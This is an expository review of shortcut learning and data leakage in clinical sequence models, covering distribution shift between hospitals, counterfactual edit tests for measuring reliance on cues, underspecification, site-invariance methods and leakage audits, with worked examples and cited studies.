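# Detecting Shortcut Learning in Sequence Models Moved Between Deployment Sites

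## What a shortcut is and why it shows up at a new site

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. Such a model can perform very well on data like its training data, but its accuracy can drop at a new site, such as another hospital where staff write and record things differently.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, trained a language model to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would go home the day after spine surgery. The data came from one academic medical centre and covered 1,956 elective operations, of which 438 ended in a next-day discharge. Notes from the day of surgery often contain phrases such as "likely home POD1" (postoperative day one) or the abbreviation "dc"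 for discharge, and such discharge words were among those that raised the model's predictions the most. So the model had partly learned to find where a clinician had already written down the answer. It would find far fewer of these phrases at a hospital where surgeons enter the plan in a separate form or write it the next morning. We would expect the model to fail there, but Cho and colleagues could not check this because they had data from only one centre.

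The name "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to a range of failures that researchers had been describing separately, for example as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect. The problem is much older than the name. Homer Warner's 1961 model, the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, failed on outside data.

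Ordinary training does not steer a model away from such cues, because it rewards whatever predicts the label and the examples do not specify how the model should solve the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that models can come to favour the unintended cue when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended one. A written discharge plan probably meets both conditions. Spotting "home tomorrow" is easier than piecing together a patient's readiness from pain, mobility and blood counts.

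### What a sequence model reads

A sequence model processes ordered units called tokens. Software must first split the record into these tokens, and how it does so determines which local recording habits appear in the model's input.

In clinical notes, the tokens are words and pieces of words. The discharge model took at most 512 tokens per patient, so even the length of a hospital's note template can affect what text reaches the model.

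A coded event history is a list of timed diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. A health-record model is a sequence model that developers first train on many such histories and then adapt to particular predictions. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) built eight of these models at a children's hospital in Toronto to compare ways of turning histories into tokens. They sorted the values of each test into ten bins, so a glucose result in the third bin could become either a single token or a token for the test followed by one for the bin. They represented time either as the patient's age in days at each event or as extra tokens for the gaps between events. Some versions also split a laboratory test into separate events for the order, specimen collection and result. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) uses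 a similar scheme, adding one token when a clinician orders a test and two more when the result arrives.

The order token may be a shortcut. It shows that someone thought the test worth doing, which is informative about the patient, but it also reflects how readily people at that hospital order tests. Guo and colleagues concluded that these workflow events reflect local practice and that benefits tied to them transfer poorly.

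Intensive-care measurements usually come as a table with a row for each hour and a column for each vital sign or blood test, and it has many gaps because nobody measures everything every hour. The "tokens" here are rows or cells converted into lists of numbers. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) used a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that processes the data along both the time and measurement axes and explicitly accounts for missing values. Earlier inspection of this design had found signs that it learns from the gaps themselves, which again partly reflect staff behavior. Jagd and colleagues also found that models from one intensive-care database did poorly on another, even though the databases overlapped heavily when plotted together, so broad similarity between datasets evidently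 does little to guarantee that a model will transfer well.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A *spurious correlation* is an unstable association between a cue and the label. It exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a model. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) give a hospital example in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they can be expected to do so at any hospital. Clinicians give them to very sick patients, so vasopressor use is also correlated with death, but the strength of that correlation depends on how willing a hospital is to prescribe them. A change in prescribing policy therefore changes the correlation even if patients' physiology stays the same.

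Such a cue becomes a *shortcut* only when a model uses it. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to tell whether passages from clinical notes documented drug abuse. The notes covered chronic-pain patients in Washington state and intensive-care patients in Boston. Drug abuse was documented in 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of the Boston ones, a difference that probably comes from how researchers had picked the notes. A classifier can therefore gain by recognising where a note comes from. To test whether classifiers did this, Ding and colleagues kept the overall share of positives fixed and moved more of the positives into the Boston part of the test set. Plain classifiers got worse as the mix moved away from the one in training, while classifiers with a correction for the source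 held up better. The gap was modest, at most 0.06 on a scale that runs to 1, so the predictions depended only partly on the source.

*Leakage* is information in the training or test data that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes a common way of producing it. Researchers who want to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take each septic patient's record from admission up to the onset of sepsis. Patients without sepsis have no onset, so the researchers take their whole stay. Anything that typically happens shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then marks the patient as a negative, though nobody at the bedside would have that information yet. Testing at a second hospital may not expose the problem either, if the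 researchers there cut the records in the same way.

A *site-specific artefact* is a pattern that comes from how a place works or keeps its records. The Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases switched its intensive-care software in 2008, and Londschien and colleagues list that change among the possible reasons why records from before and after differ. The same building a few years later can therefore count as a different site. An artefact may be harmless. It becomes a spurious correlation if it is associated with the label, and a shortcut if a model then learns to use it.

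The discharge phrase shows how these overlap. The local wording is an artefact, its link with next-day discharge can vary between hospitals, and the model's use of it is a shortcut. Cho and colleagues also call it temporal leakage, which is debatable because a phrase a surgeon typed on the day of the operation could be on the chart when the model runs. They concede that some of this language is legitimate clinical planning and that their method cannot fully separate it from leakage.

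Whether a model should use process information, such as who ordered a film and why, depends on where the model will run. Lasko and colleagues raise the more basic objection that human experts, including radiologists, use this information all the time, so it is not obvious why a model should go without it. A local habit can be a good predictor for a model that will only ever run at the hospital that trained it, at least until the habit changes, but the same cue is a liability in a model meant to be moved.

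### What changes between sites

Researchers classify the differences between sites by which probability distribution changes. If X is the inputs and Y is the label, P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the label given the input. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard types.

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) draws its examples from eICU, a database of intensive-care admissions across many American hospitals. One hospital has younger patients and more African American patients than is typical, and another has older patients. If patients with the same recorded features have the same risk at both hospitals, the hospitals differ only by covariate shift.

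Under *label shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside warning system trained on Boston data with a deterioration rate of about 4.4% per five-minute window. Its designers don't know the rate at the hospital where the system will run, and plan to estimate it from the first 500 patient-days. Until then, the system's probabilities could all be too high or all be too low.

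*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X). The same designers point out that fewer patients will deteriorate from a given physiological state at a hospital that intervenes earlier, so identical readings should get a lower risk score there.

Real moves between hospitals tend to mix these types of shift, and naming the type does not identify the cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs look different, treat this as covariate shift and reweight the data to match the new patients, but this helps little. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitors, which give different numbers for the same patient, so the measurements need to be recalibrated.

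Sequence models are particularly vulnerable to a mixed case that *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls clinical presence shift, a change in what staff record and when. Even if the patients and their diseases stay the same, both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome change, because a test that one hospital runs on every patient means something different at a hospital that runs it only when staff suspect a problem.

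### Why a good test score can hide all this

The usual score for a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't measure *calibration*, which is whether the predicted probabilities are right. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 go on to have the event. A model can keep its AUROC at a new site but lose its calibration, for example because the outcome is more or less common there.

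A *random held-out test* scores the model on a randomly chosen part of the data that was set aside before training. *External validation* scores the trained model on data from a site that contributed no training data.

In Ding and colleagues' notes, a shortcut that uses only a passage's source can beat chance on a random test split. Suppose a model gives each Washington passage a 41.1% chance of documenting drug abuse and each Boston passage 19.8%, which are the rates in the collection. Of the 1,411 positive passages, 1,040 come from Washington, and of the 2,994 negative ones, 1,506 come from Boston. Counting ties as half, the model has an AUROC of 0.62 and perfect calibration. If the collection is split at random, both halves have about the same mix of sources and rates, so the AUROC on the held-out half is again about 0.62. On Boston passages alone, the model gives every passage the same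 score, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A simple network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position rather than shape. As long as the test pictures share the training layout, a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answers, so no score can distinguish them. More test data of the same kind does not help. Splitting by patient doesn't help either, because it addresses a different problem, one person's records appearing in both the training and test sets. Splitting by date can expose a cue only if the cue has changed over the years.

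External validation can help distinguish a model that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't if the new site lacks the cue or uses it differently. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) moved a sepsis model from a Swiss intensive-care database to one from Boston, where it reached an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.750 for the same type of network with full local training. Shortcuts may account for some of this large gap, but so may differences in patients and equipment. Between any two of the study's three databases, 18 to 29 of the 48 tracked measurements had clearly different distributions. A good result at one new site is not conclusive either. Lasko and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which adding the second site's data to the training set restores performance there, but the model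 then does little better than chance at a third site.

Many studies include no external validation. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies in medical imaging, a neighbouring field, in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*. They could confirm independent external validation in 24.5% of the studies, and only 1.4% reported anything on calibration or uncertainty.

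### Encoding and reliance

A model *encodes* a cue if someone can read the cue off its internal state, and *relies* on the cue if changing it changes the prediction. Records from different hospitals differ in so many small ways that a capable model will often encode the site without necessarily relying on it. Geirhos and colleagues recount the case of a pneumonia model that had learned to identify hospital systems from chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token on the scan. This mattered because the hospital and its pneumonia rate were enough for reasonably good predictions, and the model did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

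Predictions alone also can't establish whether a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the discharge model gives higher probabilities to notes that contain "dc". Patients with such notes may well be recovering faster, so a model that ignored the abbreviation and used only the clinical details would show the same pattern. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore treats over-prediction in the presence of a cue only as grounds for suspicion. To test whether the cue affects the prediction, it uses a language model to remove the cue with as few changes as possible while preserving the meaning, then compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the edit. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures a shortcut's strength by the average change in prediction under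 such edits. It is hard to remove a cue while keeping the rest of the text intact. Deleting "likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" removes both the surgeon's plan and a remark about the patient's pain, and a drop in the predicted probability could come from either.

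## What theory says can be detected from one site or several

An investigator who suspects a cue can edit it and see whether the prediction changes, but also needs to know how to interpret the size of the change. Matton and colleagues address this with a simple model of how texts are generated. Every text has a yes-or-no label Y and a cue S, such as whether a stock phrase is present. The label affects the text only through its label-relevant content, which in a discharge note would be things like pain, mobility and blood counts. The cue affects the text separately, through wording. Label and cue can be correlated, and only this correlation, written P(S|Y), differs between sites. The proportion of texts labelled yes is the same at every site, and so is the mix of label-relevant content among patients with the same label.

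A predictor is *shortcut-invariant* if its average error stays the same however P(S|Y) changes. Under this model the best such predictor, f*, is the chance of a positive label given the content alone:

f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | content of x)

### Measuring a shortcut without labels

Ordinary training does not produce f*. A model M that has learned its training data perfectly outputs the chance of a positive label given both the content c and the cue value s. Bayes' rule splits the odds into two factors:

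P(Y=1 | c, s) / P(Y=0 | c, s) = [P(Y=1 | c) / P(Y=0 | c)] × [P(S=s | Y=1) / P(S=s | Y=0)]

The split works because, among texts with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the content. The first factor is the odds according to f*. Taking natural logarithms, and writing logit p for log[p/(1−p)], gives

logit M(x) = logit f*(x) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log[P(S=s | Y=1) / P(S=s | Y=0)]

So each value of the cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The amount is positive if that value is more common among positive cases than negative ones, negative if it is less common, and zero if it is equally common in both.

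Nobody can observe f*, so a single prediction doesn't reveal λ. But suppose an editor produces two versions of the same text that differ only in the cue. Both have the same f*, which cancels when we subtract:

logit M(x with s) − logit M(x with s′) = λ(s) − λ(s′)

The left-hand side does not contain the true label, so an investigator can measure the strength of the shortcut on unlabelled notes by averaging this difference over a batch of them. The comparison has to be in log-odds. A log-odds shift of 2.77 raises a probability of 20% to 80%, but raises a probability of 1% only to about 14%, so comparing probabilities would make the same cue look strong in one note and weak in another.

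The result depends on strong assumptions. The investigator has to know the cue and its possible values, so the method can only measure shortcuts that someone already suspects. The editor has to change only the cue. The model's output has to equal the true probability in the training data, and cue and content have to be unrelated among patients with the same outcome. Discharge phrases probably break that last condition, since even among patients who do go home the next day, surgeons are presumably more likely to write "home tomorrow" about the ones who look best. Comparing shifts across notes partly checks the assumptions. The formula implies the same shift for every text, so if the shifts vary a lot, at least one assumption is wrong.

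If the model's output isn't the true training probability, the edit still shows how much that output changes when the cue changes, which is usually what the investigator wants to know. The change just can't be linked to P(S|Y). A bad editor, such as one that deletes a remark about pain along with the discharge plan, is a more serious problem.

For coded records, a perfect editor may not exist even in principle. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) studies laboratory tests that clinicians order only for some patients. When the decision to order a test depends on the quantity being tested, one hospital's data do not determine what the untested patients' results would have been. An editor can easily delete a lactate test from a record, but to add one it must invent a result, with no way to learn from the data which results would be realistic. An analyst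 also can't cleanly separate the lactate value's contribution to a prediction from that of the decision to order the test. Software often replaces missing results with a placeholder such as −1, so the column of lactate values also records who was never tested.

Matton and colleagues tested their theory on six language models and two tasks. In one task, the models graded mathematics solutions that came with a planted opinion about whether they were correct. In the other, they distinguished attorneys from paralegals in biographies where gender was the cue. After training with a strong cue, the models' average AUROC on the mathematics task was about 0.96 when the test data kept the association between cue and label, 0.57 when the two were unrelated, and 0.07 when the association was reversed. Averaging the predictions over edited versions gave about 0.7 in all three cases.

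### A worked example

Suppose half of the patients at site A are positive, and a stock phrase appears in the notes of 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. The genuine clinical content alone gives the right answer 70% of the time.

The phrase adds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the log-odds of a positive label when it is present and subtracts 1.39 when it is absent. The content adds or subtracts only log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the phrase always outweighs it. If the content looks positive but the phrase is missing, the best available estimate at site A is a 37% chance of a positive label, so a model with a 50% threshold predicts a negative label. The model's predictions therefore always match the phrase, and they are right 80% of the time. Training has worked as intended, since no rule based on these two inputs does better at site A.

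| Where the model runs | Positives with the phrase | Negatives with the phrase | Accuracy of the model that follows the phrase | Accuracy of content alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| Site where phrase and label are unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Site where the association is reversed | 20% | 80% | 20% | 70% |

A held-out test at site A favours the model that follows the phrase by ten points. The edit test gives a warning without a second site, because adding the phrase to a note or removing it shifts that model's log-odds by 2.77, the sum of two terms of about 1.39. A model that used only the content would show no shift.

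The edit would still move the prediction by 2.77 if the phrase described a real symptom that was just as informative at every hospital, so the figure does not show that the phrase is unreliable. One site's data can show that a model relies on a cue, and how heavily. Judging whether the cue will stay reliable at other sites requires knowledge of how people produce the records, or data from another site.

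Even with data from a second site, comparing how often the phrase occurs can miss the problem. In all three rows of the table, half of all notes contain the phrase, so its overall frequency does not differ. If the second site's notes are labeled, the investigator can compare the phrase's frequency in positives and negatives. Without labels, the investigator can still detect a difference by checking how often the phrase and the content indicate the same label, provided someone can judge the content separately. The two agree in 62% of notes at site A, in 50% where the phrase is unrelated to the label, and in 38% where the association is reversed.

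### Models that tie on held-out data

In the example, training favors the shortcut because it predicts better at site A. Often, though, a model that relies on a shortcut scores about as well on held-out data as one that doesn't. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights, then determine which one it returns. These models may behave very differently at a new site.

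This can happen when some combinations of cue and content are missing from the training data, as in the pictures of stars and moons, where position and shape always indicated the same label. Matton and colleagues assume in their model that every value of the cue occurs with both labels, which rules out part of this problem.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the effect in a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's record in time order and updates a running summary as it goes. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Clinicians diagnose the injury from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have creatinine measured in the morning as part of a broad panel of tests, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra samples taken at other times, often with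 a smaller panel. The time of a test and the choice of panel therefore carry information about how worried the staff were.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the network, using three types of recurrent unit and five random seeds for each. On the ordinary test set, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that rewards catching cases with few false alarms. The researchers then shifted each patient's whole timeline in the test records by a fixed number of hours, and in a second test also removed blood tests that don't bear directly on the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed responded very differently to the same edits, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

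D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that these edits are imperfect, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carry some real information about the patient. So the average fall in scores can't be attributed entirely to shortcuts. The disagreement between near-identical networks is better evidence, since it shows that the data did not determine how much weight to give the hour and the panel.

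D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in text. They trained 100 classifiers, differing only in their random seeds, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A well-known shortcut in this task is to say yes when the two sentences share many words. All the classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. On a test set where shared words no longer reveal the answer, their accuracy varied far more, and its rank correlation with the standard score was only 0.07. Choosing the classifier with the best standard score would have been almost no help in avoiding the shortcut.

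A test for shortcuts therefore applies only to the particular trained model tested, so a hospital that retrains the model with a new seed should run the test again. When many models perform equally well, a model can avoid the shortcut without performing worse. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did as well on the ordinary test set as one trained with it.

### Reading a drop at a new site

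Comparing scores at two sites can be misleading, because a model without the shortcut can lose accuracy while a model with it does not. Suppose, in the same example, that site B has the same habit as site A, so the phrase again appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives, but its patients are harder to assess and the genuine content gives the right answer only 60% of the time. The model that follows the phrase still scores 80%, while the model that uses only content falls from 70% to 60%.

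The first half of this is quite likely in practice, since hospitals often share software, templates and billing rules.

Lasko and colleagues list many reasons for a drop in performance other than harder cases. They divide these into *experimental* sources, which careful researchers can control, and *inherent* sources, which come from how hospitals produce clinical data.

Experimental sources of a performance drop at a new site include overfitting, leakage and mismatched definitions. An overfitted model has learned patterns that were in the training set by chance. Definitions can differ even when two hospitals both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, because they may assign different codes to equivalent tests. A sequence model that has learned one code will not recognise the other, so it will do worse even if everything it learned about the test was medically sound.

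The last experimental source is using a model to answer a question it wasn't trained on. In 1997, researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die under the usual hospital care, to decide who could safely be sent home. Patients with asthma were more likely than others to survive because hospitals tended to put them straight into intensive care. They would have been in much more danger at home. Lasko and colleagues argue that the model correctly predicted survival under hospital care, and that people have wrongly blamed this case on machine learning picking up odd patterns.

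The inherent sources include causes of disease, such as diet, genes and exposure to drugs, that are more common in some places than others. Many conditions are also groups of subtypes, some easier to predict than others. If a new hospital has more patients with the easier subtypes, a model can score higher there than at its original site, which could hide the damage done by a shortcut.

Lasko and colleagues put most weight on the other inherent source, site-specific processes. Ideally, a model would use the patient's actual disease, its causes and its effects. These are mostly hidden, and the record contains only what staff chose to observe, at the times they chose, with the instruments they had. Knowing the hospital would tell us nothing more about the disease if we knew its true causes and effects, but it does tell us more when we have only the recorded observations. A powerful enough model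 can work out what it means that a test was ordered at a weekend or by a particular physician. On this account, we should expect any strong model trained on hospital records to learn shortcuts. The argument is plausible, but Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of the transport problem comes from inherent sources and how much from experimental ones. Methods that split a drop in performance into parts can help with individual cases.

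### What agreement between sites can prove

Investigators with data from several hospitals might try to identify the genuine biology by looking for what stays the same across them. For example, they could compare death rates at two hospitals among patients whose records a model cannot distinguish. They might expect the rates to match if the disease works the same way in both places.

Shahin and colleagues prove that patients whose records look alike can have different death rates at two hospitals even when the biology is the same. Suppose severe cases have a 40% risk of death and mild cases a 10% risk at both hospitals, and the record does not fully reveal who is severe. If half of the patients with similar records are severe at a large referral centre but only a fifth are at a small local hospital, the death rates are 25% and 16%. In Shahin and colleagues' own example, the gap is 9.6 percentage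 points.

They also show that whenever such a gap appears, exactly the same data could also have arisen if the biology differed between the hospitals. Matching rates don't establish that the biology is shared either, because two differences can cancel out. Comparing sites can refute a combined claim, for instance that the biology is the same *and* that the model's summary of the record captures everything relevant about the patient, but it can't show which part of the claim is false.

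Better measurements can fix this, but adding more hospitals of the same kind can't. Tests that staff perform on every patient remove the problem of selective ordering. In the simple case where a patient's state is either severe or mild, two tests with independent errors are enough to answer the question, as long as the hospitals have different mixes of patients.

### The dispute over site-invariance

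Some researchers train models whose internal state carries as little information as possible about the hospital. Zhang and Li (2026) argue for this approach in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*. They assume that a patient's record reflects both physiology and local practice, but that the outcome depends on physiology alone. Their method trains a second network to predict the hospital from the model's internal state, and penalises the model when those predictions are accurate. It also penalises the model if the best way to predict outcomes from the internal state differs between hospitals.

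Zhang and Li used data from four hospital systems, training on three and testing on the one left out, to predict deaths, readmissions and sudden deterioration. At the held-out hospital, the method reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the model's internal state 39.7% of the time, down from 72.1%. The best argument for the approach is that performance at the training hospitals did not fall, which suggests that much of the discarded information was not useful.

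Still, an improvement of 0.023 at a held-out hospital is modest, and the assumption behind it is doubtful. Local practice includes treatment, and treatment affects who dies. Even if practice had no effect on outcomes, a model might need information about a hospital's ordering habits to interpret its records.

Requiring a model's internal state to have the same distribution at every hospital also limits its performance whenever the outcome is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose that 30% of patients at one hospital have the outcome and 10% at another. If the internal state has the same distribution at both, the model must flag the same share of patients at both. No single share can match both rates, so the model's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 20 percentage points. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that this kind of invariance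 limits performance across demographic groups with different outcome rates, and the same reasoning applies to hospitals.

A weaker version requires only that the internal state look the same across hospitals among patients with the same outcome. This allows for different outcome rates, but it fails if the patients who have the outcome are sicker at one hospital. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) points out that a model can then make the two groups look alike only by giving the same internal state to patients whose disease differs in severity. Zhang and Li describe their method as approximating the weaker version, but the network that predicts the hospital doesn't receive the outcome as an input, so the penalty as they write it pushes towards the stricter version.

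The 2023 paper suggests that people who ask for invariance usually want a model whose predictions do not depend on group membership, rather than one that represents the groups identically. f* comes close to this. Changing the phrase leaves f* unchanged, but a hospital with sicker patients still gets higher predictions because its notes differ in content. We think this narrower goal is much easier to defend. Its drawback is that someone has to name the cue first, whereas a penalty on recognising the hospital applies to every local habit, including those nobody has noticed.

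Lasko and colleagues doubt that removing unstable information can work, since they think nearly everything in a medical record is unstable to some degree. They propose splitting the model in two instead. A *process model*, trained separately at each hospital, would use all the local quirks to estimate the patient's true condition, and a shared *disease model* would make predictions from that estimate. They knew of no full implementation for health records. The closest demonstration is a referral system for eye scans, which first mapped the tissue layers in a scan and then made its decision from the map. Its error rate was 5.5% on its original type of scanner and 46% on a new one. Its developers retrained only the mapping step for the new scanner, and the error rate there fell to about 3%. Retraining was easier because people can label tissue layers by hand, but there are no such labels for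 most of what goes on in a hospital patient.

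## Auditing the data for leakage and recognisable records

Lasko and colleagues list leakage among the causes of a performance drop that careful researchers can control. It makes sense to look for it first because most of the checks need only the data, and because a leak inflates the internal score. A later drop at a second hospital can then look like a failure to transfer when the original score was too high.

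Kaufman and colleagues published a taxonomy of leakage in 2012. Kapoor and Narayanan published another in 2023, in a paper that linked leakage to a reproducibility crisis in sciences that use machine learning. The 2023 taxonomy covers training and test data that are not properly separated, inputs that are not legitimate, and test data that do not represent the cases of interest. For patient records, it is more practical to classify leaks by where they get in. The main routes are information recorded after the moment of prediction, patients who appear in both the training and the test data, and labels taken from the wrong episode of care.

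### Information from after the prediction

Patient records are already complete when researchers download them, so a model meant to predict at hour 48 can easily receive information that staff entered on day ten.

In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) report leakage in their own earlier model, which used the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would later die in hospital. One input was the total length of the intensive-care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Every patient in the data stayed at least 48 hours, and longer stays were associated with more deaths, so this input helped the model predict them. In live use at hour 48, the field would be blank or contain 48 hours for every patient, and the advantage would disappear.

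A test on a second hospital's archive might well have missed this leak, because archives contain discharge times too. Uddin and colleagues tested their corrected model on eICU, an American multi-hospital database that records when each patient left the unit. The leaky version could have computed the same input there and kept its advantage across all 205 hospitals in the test. The size of that advantage is hard to estimate from the old and new scores, because the corrected version also represents measurements differently and leaves out drug data.

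Diagnosis codes pose a similar problem. In MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that supplied the training data, the codes apply to a whole hospital admission and have no timestamps, and staff typically assign them at discharge. Uddin and colleagues left them out because nobody can verify that a code was available at hour 48. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, dated each encounter's diagnoses to discharge, so that earlier predictions could not use them. They trained their model, also called TWICE, on intensive-care records from a Massachusetts health system to generate possible continuations of a patient's record. It predicts an event from how often the event occurs in 50 continuations.

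Leakage can also come from how much of each record researchers keep. In the sepsis studies that Lasko and colleagues criticise, only the septic patients' records stop early. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) may have a similar problem, although it aims to remove leakage. It again predicts next-day discharge after spine surgery. For patients who went home the next day, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, which would leave several days of notes for a week-long stay. A note that mentions the third day after surgery would then reveal that the patient did not go home the next day. The study masks discharge-related words, but that would not remove this clue. The safe rule is to stop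 every patient's record at the same point, chosen without looking at the outcome.

Even an input with a timestamp may have the wrong one. In the data that Lyu and colleagues used, 10.15% of clinical notes have a service time earlier than their creation time. The models don't read the text, but they do see the type of note, and an operative note reveals that the patient had an operation. To check whether this mattered, the researchers moved every note to when its first version was filed and scored a baseline model again. Its mean AUROC went from 0.8444 to 0.8434. Scores fell on 24 tasks, rose on 21 and stayed the same on two. Training the same model twice can produce a difference of that size, so the researchers kept the original times.

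This null result shows that a flaw affecting one note in ten need not matter, but its scope is narrow. The check used only the baseline, which works on a table of summaries, and not TWICE itself. A change in one task might not show in an average over more than 40, and a note dated too early could help a model that reads the text of the notes much more than it helps the baseline.

An input can also be recorded after the event but before the label's timestamp. The same records have no marker for intubation, so the label for "new ventilation" starts slightly late, when staff first chart the ventilator's settings. In one stay that Lyu and colleagues followed, the predicted risk of ventilation rose to 0.86 about two hours before the first charted setting. When they removed everything recorded in the two hours before that prediction, the predicted risk fell by 0.56. They acknowledge that the rise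 may reflect care that had already begun. All the timestamps could be correct, and the information would be available at the bedside, so the model might well perform as strongly in live use. Its predictions would still be of little use, because it would be detecting ventilation that had already started.

### The same patient in training and test

Many patients contribute more than one record. If researchers split the records at random, the same patient often appears in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognising patients from the training set and repeating their labels. This gain disappears with new patients, whether at another hospital or the original one.

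A chest X-ray benchmark provides the clearest measurement of this effect, and its tests work equally well on sequences. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined 29,083 X-rays from 10,479 patients. The task was to predict eight diagnoses. Each X-ray came with 11 values from the patient's health record, such as age, heart rate and haemoglobin. The original split assigned X-rays at random, so 76.9% of the test X-rays belonged to patients who were also in the training or validation data. All X-rays of one patient carried the same 11 values and the same labels, even if they were taken years apart. Very few patients had the same 11 values as another patient, so the values identified patients almost uniquely.

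To see how much a model could gain from this, Bui and colleagues built a lookup table, which requires no training. For each test X-ray, it copies the labels of the first training example with the same 11 values, or outputs "no" if none matches. The table scored 0.717 on F2, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises missed cases more than false alarms. The best trained models scored 0.737. Bui and colleagues then split the test set by whether the patient also appeared in the training data. Models that used only the record values scored 0.930 on patients from the training data and 0.322 on new patients. Labelling every case positive would have scored 0.335 on the new patients.

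The overlap had also led to wrong conclusions about methods. In the original benchmark, the record values predicted every diagnosis better than the images did, and the best classifiers were always ensembles of deep decision trees, which are good at memorising exact combinations. After Bui and colleagues separated the patients and corrected the labels, the 11 record values did no better than predicting positive for every case. Image features and the patient's earlier diagnoses did better than that, and the tree ensembles no longer consistently performed best.

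With language models, the same patient can end up in both the training and test data in less obvious ways. In *Prompting is not enough*, Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 21 recordings of surgeons talking to the families of children with scoliosis. They wanted software to label what people were doing in each stretch of talk, such as explaining a risk or checking that the family had understood. Two of the 19 children appeared in two recordings each, so splitting the data by recording could put one of a child's consultations in the training set and the other in the test set.

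Some prompts were *few-shot*, meaning they showed the language model a few labelled examples before the question. The researchers had left out examples from the recording under test, but for 3 of the 21 recordings, an example still came from the same child's other recording.

Saved outputs caused a leak that is much harder to spot. Running a large language model is slow, so the team stored its predictions for every patient and later used them as inputs to a second, smaller model. Suppose the second model is tested on patient B and trained on the stored predictions for everyone else, including patient A. If the prompt for A contained a labelled example from B, then B's labels have influenced the training data, even though the prompt for B was clean. This affected 3 of the 19 rounds of testing. To avoid it, researchers have to choose new examples and rerun the language model for each round,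 so they lose the time that storing the outputs was meant to save. Modenesi and colleagues excluded the affected results and did not estimate how much the leaks had inflated them.

### Labels from the wrong episode

A patient who had pneumonia in March may not have it in September. Researchers who copy one set of diagnoses to all of a patient's visits will therefore mislabel some visits.

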